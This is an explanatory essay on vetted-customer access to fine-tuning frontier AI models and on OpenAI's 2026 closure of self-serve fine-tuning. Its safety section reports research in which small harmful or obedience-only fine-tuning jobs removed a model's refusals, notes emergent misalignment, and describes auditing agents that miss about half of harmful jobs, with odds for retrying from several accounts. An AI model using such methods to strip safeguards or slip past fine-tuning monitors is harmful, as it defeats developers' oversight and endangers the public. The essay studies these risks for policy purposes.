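# Who May Fine-Tune the Strongest AI Models: Objections to Vetted-Customer Access

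## What fine-tuning is and how developers restrict it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a customer's own data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text by calculating with billions of stored numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights during the original training. Fine-tuning adjusts them, which changes how the model behaves in every later request. Businesses fine-tune a model to make it good at one specialised task, and researchers do it to study how training changes a model.

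Developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, let few outsiders fine-tune their best systems. Some allow it only for customers they have checked, invited or signed to large contracts. Critics say this favors big companies and governments, while defenders consider it a reasonable precaution because fine-tuning can undo a model's safeguards. OpenAI used to let customers fine-tune some models without being individually selected, but it is closing that service in stages and plans to finish in January 2027.

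### What training adds to a prompt

A prompt is the text a user sends to a model with a request. It can contain instructions, background documents and a few worked examples, all of which influence the answer. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the user has to send this material again for it to influence the next answer.

That becomes a handicap with car warranty claims, for example. When a car under warranty breaks down, a technician writes up the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault and the repair. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to read the complaint and the cause and propose the repair, so that claims adjusters could decide faster. They had about two million past claims, far too many to fit in a prompt, from PCMI, which sells software to insurers and employs one of the paper's authors. The notes are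 also full of trade shorthand ("r&r", "no crank"), and they record what happened in actual claims, which can differ from online car repair advice.

The team fine-tuned a small model with 8 billion weights. They froze the original weights and trained a much smaller set of extra numbers that modify them, a common method that uses fewer computing resources. They compared the results with 200 human-verified claims. Without fine-tuning, but with a prompt that spelled out the required format, the model gave a usable answer in 29.5% of cases, and 64.4% of those closely matched the recorded repair. After fine-tuning, every answer was usable and 81.5% closely matched.

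The increase in usable answers somewhat overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, because a different small model, Qwen-Instruct, reached 97.5% with a prompt alone. However, its usable answers matched the record only 62.1% of the time, about 19 points below the fine-tuned model, and that gap is hard to attribute to formatting. Mo and colleagues report that the advantage also held against large commercial models. They argue that prompting does not change which outputs are probable, which is too strong, since a prompt does change the probabilities for its own request. But a prompt cannot convey the pattern of two million cases, and its effect does not last beyond that request.

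OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, lists four more mundane advantages: a customer can supply more examples than fit into one request, send shorter and cheaper prompts, train on sensitive data without repeating it in each request, and get a small, fast model to do a job for which a large one would cost too much. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain its job recommendations, shortened its prompts by 80%, and then went from sending job seekers fewer than one million messages a month to sending roughly 20 million. Many customers need none of this, and OpenAI says in the guide that good prompting may be enough, but customers who do need it have no full substitute for fine-tuning.

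### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

The warranty project used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. Here the input was the complaint and the cause, and the desired output was the repair on record. In the notation of *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), a comparison of the two kinds of fine-tuning, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

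L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

where x is an input, y the desired output, and p_θ(y | x) the probability that the model with weights θ gives to that output. A recorded repair that the model thought unlikely adds a lot to the sum, so training works hardest on the cases the model would have got wrong. The method does not require millions of examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at 10 and advises developers to start with 50 good ones.

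Reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores instead of example answers. The customer supplies a grader, which may be a short program or another language model, and training favours answers that score high. The same insurer could build a grader from the scale that Mo and colleagues gave their human evaluators, with 1 for a proposal that fully covers the recorded repair, 0.8 for one with only minor omissions, and so on down to 0 for something unrelated. For each claim, the training system would sample several proposals, score them and adjust the model's weights to make the better ones more likely, which is the cycle that OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes. Training maximises the expected score E[R(y)], where y is now an answer that the model produced and R(y) is its score.

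The model can therefore arrive at good answers, and reasoning behind them, that no example contained. But the task has to meet certain conditions. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. If it can succeed by luck, training rewards lucky guesses. For example, if an insurer graded only whether the model chose "pay" or "refuse", a random guess would get a high score about half the time. OpenAI recommends splitting such a task into finer categories and advises against tasks on which qualified experts disagree.

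Developers can also use the two kinds in sequence. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, to decide mortgage applications and explain its decisions, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the explanations for the supervised stage. When its decision contradicted the true outcome, the researchers had it diagnose the mistake and try again. They used GPT-5 only to generate text, and trained a model whose weights they could obtain.

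### Who holds the weights

Both kinds of fine-tuning need access to the weights, and whoever holds the weights controls that access. GPT-5 is a closed model, meaning that its developer keeps the weights and customers can use the model only through the developer's service or a cloud provider's. To fine-tune a closed model, a customer uploads a file of examples. The provider trains the model on its computers, keeps the new version there, and gives the customer a name to use when sending requests to it.

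This gives the provider a say at every step. OpenAI automatically screens training data before a reinforcement job can run, and according to its *Safety checks*, it tests all fine-tuned models. It also decides which models it offers for training, to whom, and for how long. It has this power because it holds the weights, so no law has to grant it.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The warranty project used one, a small model related to the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1, and Mo and colleagues trained it on premises so that no claims data left the organisation. DeepSeek did not have to approve the customer or the purpose. A licence can forbid particular uses of an open-weight model, but the developer cannot disable copies that people have downloaded. Cloud companies also provide paid services for training such models, and Microsoft offers two of them, Ministral-3B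 and Qwen3 32B, for fine-tuning. Microsoft could refuse a customer, but the customer could still fine-tune the same weights on another machine.

### The five gates

The trusted-customer tier is a middle option between letting everyone fine-tune a model and letting nobody outside the company do so. It is open only to customers whom the developer, a cloud provider or a government has approved. Approval usually involves vetting, which means checking who the applicant is and sometimes what it intends to do. There are five kinds of gate in practice, and a developer can combine them.

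- Identity checks: OpenAI asks organisations that want its most advanced models for a government-issued ID from a supported country, and Business Standard reports that one ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days.
- Invitation: Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, restricts reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 to invited customers, and Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* refers anyone interested to their account team.
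- Minimum spending: OpenAI charges at least $10 million per client for a service in which its engineers adapt models to the client's data and build applications on them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is charging at least $10 million per client*, which relays a report by The Information.
- Country or ownership rules: under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the developer of the Claude models bars any company in which firms headquartered in regions it does not serve, China among them, directly or indirectly hold more than half the ownership.
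- Government approval: in June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to customers whom the US government had approved, in a process that Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI sharing names and officials giving feedback.

A passport shows who is applying, an ownership threshold shows who controls the applicant, and a contract for $10 million shows that the applicant can pay. None of these shows what the applicant will train the model to do, and safety depends mostly on that. When OpenAI introduced its identity check, Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called it a "baby step" in comments to IT Brew (2025) and warned that anyone who thought a lock on the front door was enough had a false sense of security.

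### Permission to use, permission to train

Of those five examples, only Microsoft's invitations are specifically about fine-tuning. OpenAI's $10 million service includes adapting models, among many other things. The other three concern permission to use a model, which is separate from permission to fine-tune it.

In its documentation, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 to developers starting new work, but the models it lists for fine-tuning are versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from April 2025 and one version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A customer can thus be allowed to use the recommended model but have no way to fine-tune it. Microsoft lets invited customers fine-tune a newer model, a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, but this is still not the latest. Microsoft did not announce this gated form of general availability until May 2026.

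A company that may not use a model cannot fine-tune it either, because it could not test or run the result. Companies that Anthropic's ownership rule excludes therefore cannot fine-tune its models. Permission to use a model does not imply permission to fine-tune it. In June 2026, approved customers could send requests to GPT-5.6, but OpenAI's guide still does not list it for fine-tuning.

Much more is public about limits on who may use a model than about limits on who may fine-tune one. OpenAI itself announced the limited release in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) traced the restriction to two White House offices and called it the first time that the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The government had lifted the limit by early July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported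 which federal body had done the testing and that OpenAI had not wanted a staggered release. By contrast, Microsoft's documentation addresses access to GPT-5 fine-tuning in a footnote under a table and gives no criteria for an invitation. The $10 million figure became public through press reports.

Much of the evidence about how developers choose whom to trust therefore has to come from disputes about model use. These disputes are good evidence of the screening checks, such as identity documents, ownership thresholds and lists of names, because applicants for fine-tuning have to pass the same checks. They are weaker evidence of how a developer judges a request to fine-tune, because it may have reason to be stricter about such requests and has published less about them.

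### Three objections and the safety claim

Critics object to trusted-customer tiers on three grounds. One is that the tiers favour large organisations. Requiring a minimum spend or an invitation through an account team suits organisations that already buy a lot. The Decoder names two clients for OpenAI's custom work, the US Department of Defense and Grab, a large South-East Asian technology company. If fine-tuning makes a model more accurate or cheaper to run, customers who get it gain an advantage over competitors who do not, whether or not they are safer customers.

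Another objection is that vetting excludes researchers and small firms. A university group cannot study how training changes a frontier model if it is not allowed to train one, and a start-up with excellent specialised data cannot use it to build a product on the best available model. Many of these exclusions would be wrongful refusals, meaning that the group or firm would have used the access legitimately. No one counts them, since most of those affected never apply.

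The last is unaccountable discretion. The developer chooses who gets access, and the applicant may not learn the criteria or the reasons and may have nowhere to appeal. OpenAI's identity check for using its models is a partial example. Business Standard reports that not every organisation will qualify, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport disqualified its holder wherever they lived. The thread also includes a complaint that Persona, the contractor that runs the checks, has published very little about which countries it supports or why.

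Resolving one objection can leave others unresolved. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address the complaint about discretion but would not lower a $10 million minimum. A low price would help the start-up but not an applicant whom the developer turned down without a reason. If a government took over the approvals, some of the developer's discretion would pass to officials.

The safety argument against all of these objections is that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards a developer built into a model, so only customers vetted as trustworthy should be able to fine-tune the most capable models.

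## The safety case for limiting who may fine-tune strong models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help making a weapon, and fine-tuning can weaken these refusals. Automatic checks on customers' training data catch only some harmful fine-tuning jobs, and a job they miss can do more damage if the model is more capable. Defenders of trusted-customer tiers argue that letting fewer people train the strongest models, and knowing who they are, would reduce the number of attempts and let the developer trace the ones that succeed.

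### How easily refusals come undone

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration of the problem on a commercial service. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with almost any harmful request. Another ten examples, which contained nothing explicitly toxic and only taught the model to put obedience first, had much the same effect. A hundred or fewer examples were enough to largely remove safeguards that developers build with thousands or millions.

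Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a study aid for high school students. The company trusts the original safeguards and doesn't check whether they still work after the training, so it discovers the problem only when the chatbot gives a student something harmful.

These results are three years old. The researchers shared them with OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI now tests every fine-tuned model, so the 20-cent attack may well fail today. But the underlying weakness remains. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning turned some safe answers into unsafe ones. Other answers became so incoherent that automated judges could not rate their safety reliably, so a simple count of "unsafe" answers can mislead. The paper's figures for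 a small Llama model, an open-weight model from Meta, are also weak evidence about a commercial service with its own checks.

Accidental damage is a poor reason to vet customers. A hospital with a clean record can weaken a model's refusals by training it on discharge letters, and an identity check wouldn't prevent that. It also wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. The developer can deal with both problems by testing each fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. The case for vetting therefore depends on how many customers who mean harm get past the automatic checks.

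### What automatic checks miss

*Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defence against harmful fine-tuning, holds the provider wholly responsible for safety because the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. It warns that failures could expose the provider to legal liability. The paper also assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples in a customer's file from the harmless ones. The obedience examples from 2023 make that assumption plausible, since a filter for toxic text would find none in them.

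A provider can inspect the whole fine-tuning job instead. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that examines the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. At a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, it caught 50% of the harmful ones. It did better than other detectors, but the paper concludes that attackers can still frequently evade it and that it needs more work before a provider could rely on it. Commercial providers' own checks may be better or worse.

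A 50% catch rate gives less protection when an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, someone who submits one job from each of three accounts has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at least once. A provider that knows who its customers are can end all of a customer's access after catching one bad job, so the attacker needs a new identity for the next attempt. OpenAI's limit on reusing an ID makes repeated attempts harder.

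This is a good argument for identity checks but a much weaker one for invitations or a $10 million minimum, because a provider can ban a repeat offender without hand-picking its customers. Those stricter requirements are justified only if they keep out people who would have succeeded on their first attempt.

Identification also helps after an attack. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a provider can detect an attack through its fine-tuning service and revoke access, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model. They are optimistic about detection if the best available detector misses half the harmful jobs. But the provider still hosts the resulting model, so it can monitor the customer's use and switch the model off, though it can't undo what the customer has already done.

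### Why the strength of the model matters

Removing a model's refusals mostly exposes what the model could already do. The damage from a harmful fine-tuning job that screening misses therefore depends on the model's existing abilities, and developers have set thresholds for when those become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and "Critical" if, for example, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

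An attacker who removes the refusals from a model far below the "High" threshold may get offensive text or a better scam email. The same attack on a model above that threshold could help a novice make weapons. A detector that misses half the harmful fine-tuning jobs might therefore be tolerable for the weaker model but reckless to rely on for the stronger one.

This reasoning supports limiting who may fine-tune the strongest models. It gives a developer little reason to restrict fine-tuning of an old model whose abilities, even with its refusals removed, are already easy to get elsewhere.

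### Three proposals for graded access

The theory behind these tiers predates them. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep hold of their AI systems and let other people interact with them at arm's length. The developer restricts how people use a system and stops them from escaping the restrictions by modifying it, including through fine-tuning. Customers can still have a model fine-tuned, but the developer carries out the training and vets the changes. It can also give different types of user different levels of access. The developer makes these decisions by default. Shevlane considers the objection that this centralises power, and he allows that developers could hand decisions to outsiders or be regulated by governments.

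*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on AI in cyberattack and cyberdefence, gives developers a further reason to choose among customers. It proposes that they give defenders an advantage over attackers, an approach it calls differential access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones through identity checks and detailed controls, and restrict the riskiest to a few selected defenders. In the most extreme version, only the developer and governments would have access.

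The developer would pick one of these approaches after assessing the model, including what others could build by fine-tuning it. It would also rate each defender on how securely they could use the capability and how much the rest of society depends on them. In the paper's example of managed access, small businesses and the general public don't get access because they rate low on both.

The proposal concerns access to use a model, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. A developer could let a power company fine-tune a model and turn away a start-up with equally honest intentions, because protecting the power company protects more people. This would favour large organisations, as critics say tiers do, but for a safety reason. That reason applies only to customers whose work protects others, so it would not justify favouring a large bank that wanted to fine-tune a model to sell more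 mortgages.

*Asymmetry by Design* also criticises developers for often basing access decisions on how criminals could misuse a capability, without asking whether defenders could adopt it safely. As a result, some organisations needlessly go without useful tools. Meanwhile, determined attackers may steal a model, build their own or use an open-weight one that is slightly behind the frontier, so a restriction can leave defenders worse off against attackers it didn't stop.

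Toh and Jain would take the decision away from developers. They sort AI systems into tiers for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could use and download the learning systems, while only vetted organisations with approved purposes could use the frontier ones, and the freedom to fine-tune a system would depend on its tier. They assess each system on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its domain (D), and its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The system's tier T is the highest that any of these indicates:

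T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

A moderately capable model would therefore go into the frontier tier if its developer offered it for defence work. The rule is cautious because a good result on one measure cannot offset an alarming result on another.

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign the tiers. Developers could assign them quickly, but nobody would check their decisions. Regulators could set legal thresholds, which would carry authority but be slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, although they admit that the science of evaluation is young and that these bodies would have to coordinate across borders. They also acknowledge that restricting frontier access concentrates capability in fewer hands. Giving vetted researchers and auditors access would reduce this problem but not remove it.

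The proposal also includes a formula for how widely a developer may share a system: X ≤ B(C, A, D, S). X is the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous downloads, and B is the maximum that the system's risks allow. B never rises as capability (C), autonomy (A) or the consequences of failure (D) increase, and never falls as demonstrated safety (S) improves. But Toh and Jain give no values for B, so someone who accepted the proposal would know that a stronger model needs tighter limits on access, but not whether a particular limit was too tight.

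### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks, contain little about who may fine-tune. METR compared twelve of them, and in the passages it quotes on safeguards for released models, only Amazon and NVIDIA mention fine-tuning by customers. Amazon commits to training its models to resist malicious fine-tuning. If that worked completely, the company would have much less need to vet customers.

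In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA promises measures to "restrict at-will fine tuning of frontier AI models without safeguards" in NeMo Customizer, its fine-tuning software. "At-will" here refers to customers retraining such models on demand, not to NVIDIA turning customers away as it pleases. The measures are meant to make it harder for customers to train a model on dangerous tasks or reduce how often it refuses requests.

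The promise had little immediate effect because NVIDIA was not developing any frontier models when the framework took effect in August 2025. The company defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence. The framework does mention know-your-customer checks, but these depend on how much output a user needs, not on whether the user wants to train a model.

Other frameworks come closer to a trusted-customer tier, though they cover using models rather than fine-tuning them. Google DeepMind lists user verification among its possible safeguards. Microsoft may release an advanced model to groups of trusted users first, to learn how it performs before general release. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy called for criteria for giving trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, and for other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logs, that would give equivalent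 assurance. Anthropic's approach applies best to fine-tuning, because permission to fine-tune a model is partly permission to reduce its safeguards.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR also quotes, commit to safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they release the model. A developer could cite vetting its customers as a step toward meeting this commitment, but the quoted measure does not require it.

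It is hard to hold a company to most of these promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They think low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also calculate that a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would score 54%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, which makes those decisions hard to predict or check. A rejected customer would struggle to show that a developer had broken such a vague promise.

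### When a gate is worth having

Suppose that 100,000 customers apply to fine-tune a strong model, and that 0.1% of them, or 100, are malicious. The developer's screening rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. These figures are illustrative.

The screen stops 80 malicious applicants and lets 20 through. It also refuses 9,990 of the 99,900 legitimate applicants, or about 125 for each malicious applicant it stops. The screen makes the customer base safer by reducing the malicious share of admitted customers from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500. But because malicious applicants are so rare to begin with, more than 99% of the applicants it refuses meant no harm, and a refusal is very weak evidence against an applicant.

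Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of applicants who are malicious.
- d is the share of malicious applicants that the screen stops.
- H is the average harm averted by stopping one of them.
- f is the share of legitimate applicants that the screen refuses.
- L is the average loss from one wrongful refusal, including losses to people who would have benefited from the applicant's work.

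With N applicants, the screen stops N·p·d malicious ones and so averts harm worth N·p·d·H. It also refuses N·(1−p)·f legitimate ones, at a loss of N·(1−p)·f·L. N appears in both totals and cancels out. If we ignore the cost of running the screen, it is worth having when

p·d·H > (1−p)·f·L

So in the example, H has to be more than about 125 times L. If a wrongful refusal costs $10,000, stopping a malicious applicant has to prevent at least about $1.25 million of harm on average. A model that can only improve scam emails would probably fail this test. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might pass even if only one malicious customer in 10,000 succeeded, as long as a successful attack did more than $12.5 billion of damage.

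People who agree on the formula can still disagree about H. H covers only the harm that the refusal prevents, so it is small if a refused attacker can do almost the same thing with an open-weight model, however dangerous the closed model is.

They can also disagree about d, which should count only attackers whom other checks would have missed. Suppose automatic checks already catch half of all malicious jobs, whoever submits them. Then 40 of the 80 attackers the screen stops would have failed anyway. The screen still causes 9,990 wrongful refusals but prevents only 40 attacks, so the number of wrongful refusals per prevented attack doubles to about 250.

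The 2025 auditing agent has measured error rates to compare with the invented ones, although it screens fine-tuning jobs rather than applicants. If the same share of 100,000 jobs were malicious, a detector with the agent's error rates would catch 50 of the 100 malicious jobs and wrongly flag 999 others. That is about 20 false alarms per catch, far fewer than the 125 in the invented example, and a developer can have a person review a flagged job before deciding whether to refuse it. On these numbers, it makes sense to screen jobs first and to vet applicants only for models so dangerous that letting the other 50 malicious jobs through would be unacceptable.

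The formula also adds up losses without regard to who bears them. Suppose that half of the legitimate applicants are large firms and half are small, and that the screen refuses 5% of the large firms and 15% of the small ones, perhaps because small firms have shorter records. The overall rate is still 10%, so if L is unchanged, the test gives the same result as before. But small firms now receive about 7,500 of the 9,990 wrongful refusals, or three quarters. If a refusal also harms a small firm more, because it has no engineers to adapt another model, small firms bear an even larger share of the total loss.

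## How OpenAI opened fine-tuning to the public and then closed it

Small firms did not always have to pass such a screen. From August 2023 to May 2026, an ordinary OpenAI customer could fine-tune a GPT model by uploading a file of examples and paying a few dollars. OpenAI later required an identity check for one kind of fine-tuning, and then began closing the whole service.

### Fine-tuning for $2.40

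In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could already fine-tune its older GPT-3 models. OpenAI charged for training by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Three passes through a file of 100,000 tokens, about as long as a short novel, would cost $2.40. In early tests, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the stronger GPT-4 on some narrow tasks, and some testers shortened their prompts by up to 90%.

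OpenAI's safeguards were two automatic filters, one built on GPT-4, that checked the training data for material that conflicted with its safety standards. That same year, Qi and colleagues used the service to remove the model's refusals for less than 20 cents.

By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI. The company predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models, and said that most could get good results quickly with the self-serve service. The count includes every model trained, whether or not customers went on to use it, so it shows wide interest but not how much of it lasted.

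### An ID and a selfie

OpenAI announced a trial of reinforcement fine-tuning in December 2024. In May 2025, Sharma (2025) announced in *Fine-tuning updates*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that any "verified organization" could now use the method to train o4-mini, a small reasoning model. Organisations that shared their data with OpenAI paid half price. Sharma wrote that one trial customer, Accordance, had improved the model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%.

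To verify an organisation, someone had to photograph a government-issued ID and their own face, and the contractor Persona compared the two. OpenAI had introduced the check a month earlier for access to some advanced models. The stated aim was safe use, according to *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (Gülen, 2025). The rules have since become stricter. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, whereas in 2025 they could use the same ID to verify another after 90 days. For some products, OpenAI also asks for business records and details of the organisation's activities or intended use.

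The safety argument is strongest for this kind of check, and an honest two-person firm should be able to pass it as easily as a bank can.

Some users passed immediately, but others refused to try, including one in Sharma's thread who thought the risk of handing over a government ID "a smidge too high". In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, another forum thread, users complained that they had to register a payment method even if they had prepaid, and that the site kept giving them the same expired link after a failed attempt. A user in *Organization could not be verified* had paid $200 and then failed verification with a passport, a driving licence and a national ID. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a solo developer in Taiwan reported that the form had locked permanently because the ID was in Chinese and the OpenAI account was in English.

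People rarely post about a check that worked, so we can't tell from these threads how often it failed. Most of the complaints were about using models, not fine-tuning them. But reinforcement fine-tuning required the same check, so a broken link could keep a customer out of that too.

One user in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* reported that the verification check was more lenient for big spenders. OpenAI then had five usage tiers, based mainly on how much a customer had bought. Without verification, customers in the lower three tiers could not use o3 or o4-mini, while those in the top two lost only some features. So large an exception is odd for a safety check, even though OpenAI can learn something about a customer from a long payment history. The exception applied to using the models, and Sharma's announcement mentions no similar one for reinforcement fine-tuning.

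### Closing in stages

On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding down its fine-tuning service. The first four dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products it is retiring. OpenAI added the last one in October.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New fine-tuning jobs for organisations that have never run one |
| 2 July 2026 | New jobs for organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
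| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models, babbage-002 and davinci-002 |
| 6 January 2027 | New jobs for everyone else |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, with all their fine-tuned versions |

The first two steps favoured existing customers. A start-up founded in June 2026 could not fine-tune anything, while a competitor already using a fine-tuned model could keep training new ones until January. The competitor had this advantage only because it had started earlier, not because of safety or size.

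The extra months were less useful than they seemed, though. The public could use reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini, which OpenAI shut down on schedule in October, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A developer in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* pointed out that customers could still train GPT-4.1 nano when it had only three months left. A model trained on the last permitted day, 6 January, will run for eight days.

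OpenAI announced the 14 January shutdown three months ahead, although it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), an article from the small technology site Digital Matters, points out that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice.

Customers cannot move their training to a newer OpenAI model, because OpenAI never listed the GPT-5 family for self-serve fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano to customers who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, but the newer model has none of their training. A user in *With gpt-4o being deprecated* had worried about this in early 2026. Others may have missed the problem, because two entries from 2023 on OpenAI's page still said that fine-tuned models were "not affected" when OpenAI retired their base models. Digital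 Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) warned that those entries did not apply to the 2026 shutdowns.

### Why OpenAI closed it

Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for improving AI systems without retraining them, so his employer benefits if fewer developers need fine-tuning.

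Good evidence supports part of this. When OpenAI launched the service in 2023, the advertised benefits included following instructions more closely, keeping to a format and adopting a company's tone. If a newer model can do these things from a prompt, many customers no longer need to fine-tune one.

Prices have also fallen. In 2023, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $12 per million tokens of input. GPT-6 Luna, the replacement that OpenAI recommends for the January models, costs $0.10. A customer that had used fine-tuning to cut its prompts by 80%, as Indeed did, would need prompts five times as long without it, but the input would still cost about a twenty-fourth as much on Luna as it did in 2023. The saving is smaller for customers who had since moved to a cheaper fine-tuned model. Unless the customer turns reasoning off, Luna also reasons before it answers, which Digital Matters warns can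 make responses slower and more expensive.

The explanation is weaker for customers who trained a model on a large collection of their own cases. In Mo and colleagues' warranty project, for example, a prompt could control the format of the model's answers but could not supply the record of which repairs mechanics had made.

Low use is plausible, but the passages Sawers quotes contain no figures. He also quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems. Voss took the closure as a strong signal that the average AI engineer doesn't want to fine-tune, but an inference from the closure isn't independent evidence of low demand. OpenAI may also have reduced demand. In May 2026 the newest models the public could fine-tune were thirteen months old, so a customer had to choose between fine-tuning GPT-4.1 and prompting the much newer GPT-5.5. Many who chose GPT-5.5 might have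 fine-tuned it if they could.

The idea that OpenAI closed fine-tuning because it was short of computing capacity is mostly a guess. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a user speculated that OpenAI had given up on fine-tuning until its data-centre project, Stargate, provided spare chips. Another user, in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, suspected that the company wanted to save money. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy and whom Sawers also quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both providers and customers. Serving everyone the same model is certainly simpler than hosting thousands of variants, but none of the three cites OpenAI's costs or any shortage at the company.

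Safety is the least convincing explanation for the closure. It isn't among the reasons Sawers quotes, and if OpenAI had thought it dangerous to let the public fine-tune GPT-4.1, it would have had little reason to let existing customers continue for another eight months. The safety case is also weak for such an old model.

Safety concerns might better explain why OpenAI never let the public fine-tune GPT-5, which is more capable. But a lack of capacity or commercial interest might also explain it.

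### What small developers lost

In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini would stop working when OpenAI retired the original, wasting the money and computing time spent on it. The fine-tuned model will stop working on 14 January. The user who suspected cost-cutting thought the closure weakened the main appeal of OpenAI's services.

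A year earlier, a solo developer trying to build a start-up had reacted to OpenAI's identity check in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*. Administrative work took time away from the product, and the developer had neither a big company's leverage nor a personal contact at OpenAI. The developer decided to keep alternatives ready, even if that took time and energy. The closure of fine-tuning is also a good example of the risk of depending on OpenAI.

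None of these developers says how much they lost. For many, the training fee is probably a small part of the loss, since someone also has to collect good examples, test the model and build a product around it. The customer still owns the examples and can use them to train an open-weight model, but then has to run the new model or pay someone to do so, and test everything again.

Larger companies are better prepared for that. Voss describes a small elite, including the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, that trains models more than ever, using its own specialists and computing clusters. He says everyone else now improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model instead. A small firm with unusual data may do worse this way, even if most small firms do fine.

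### What OpenAI offers instead

OpenAI had not reopened fine-tuning by late November 2026. Its *Changelog* records the releases of GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, but no fine-tuning for any of them. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises start-ups on choosing a model, writing prompts and adjusting how long the model reasons.

OpenAI now does more of the specialisation itself. In November it released healthcare versions of several models. These come with software for clinical questions and search a dedicated index of medical sources. Only approved organisations can use GPT-6 Rosalind, which is for biological research. According to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026), any customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations, can request access to a version for lawyers.

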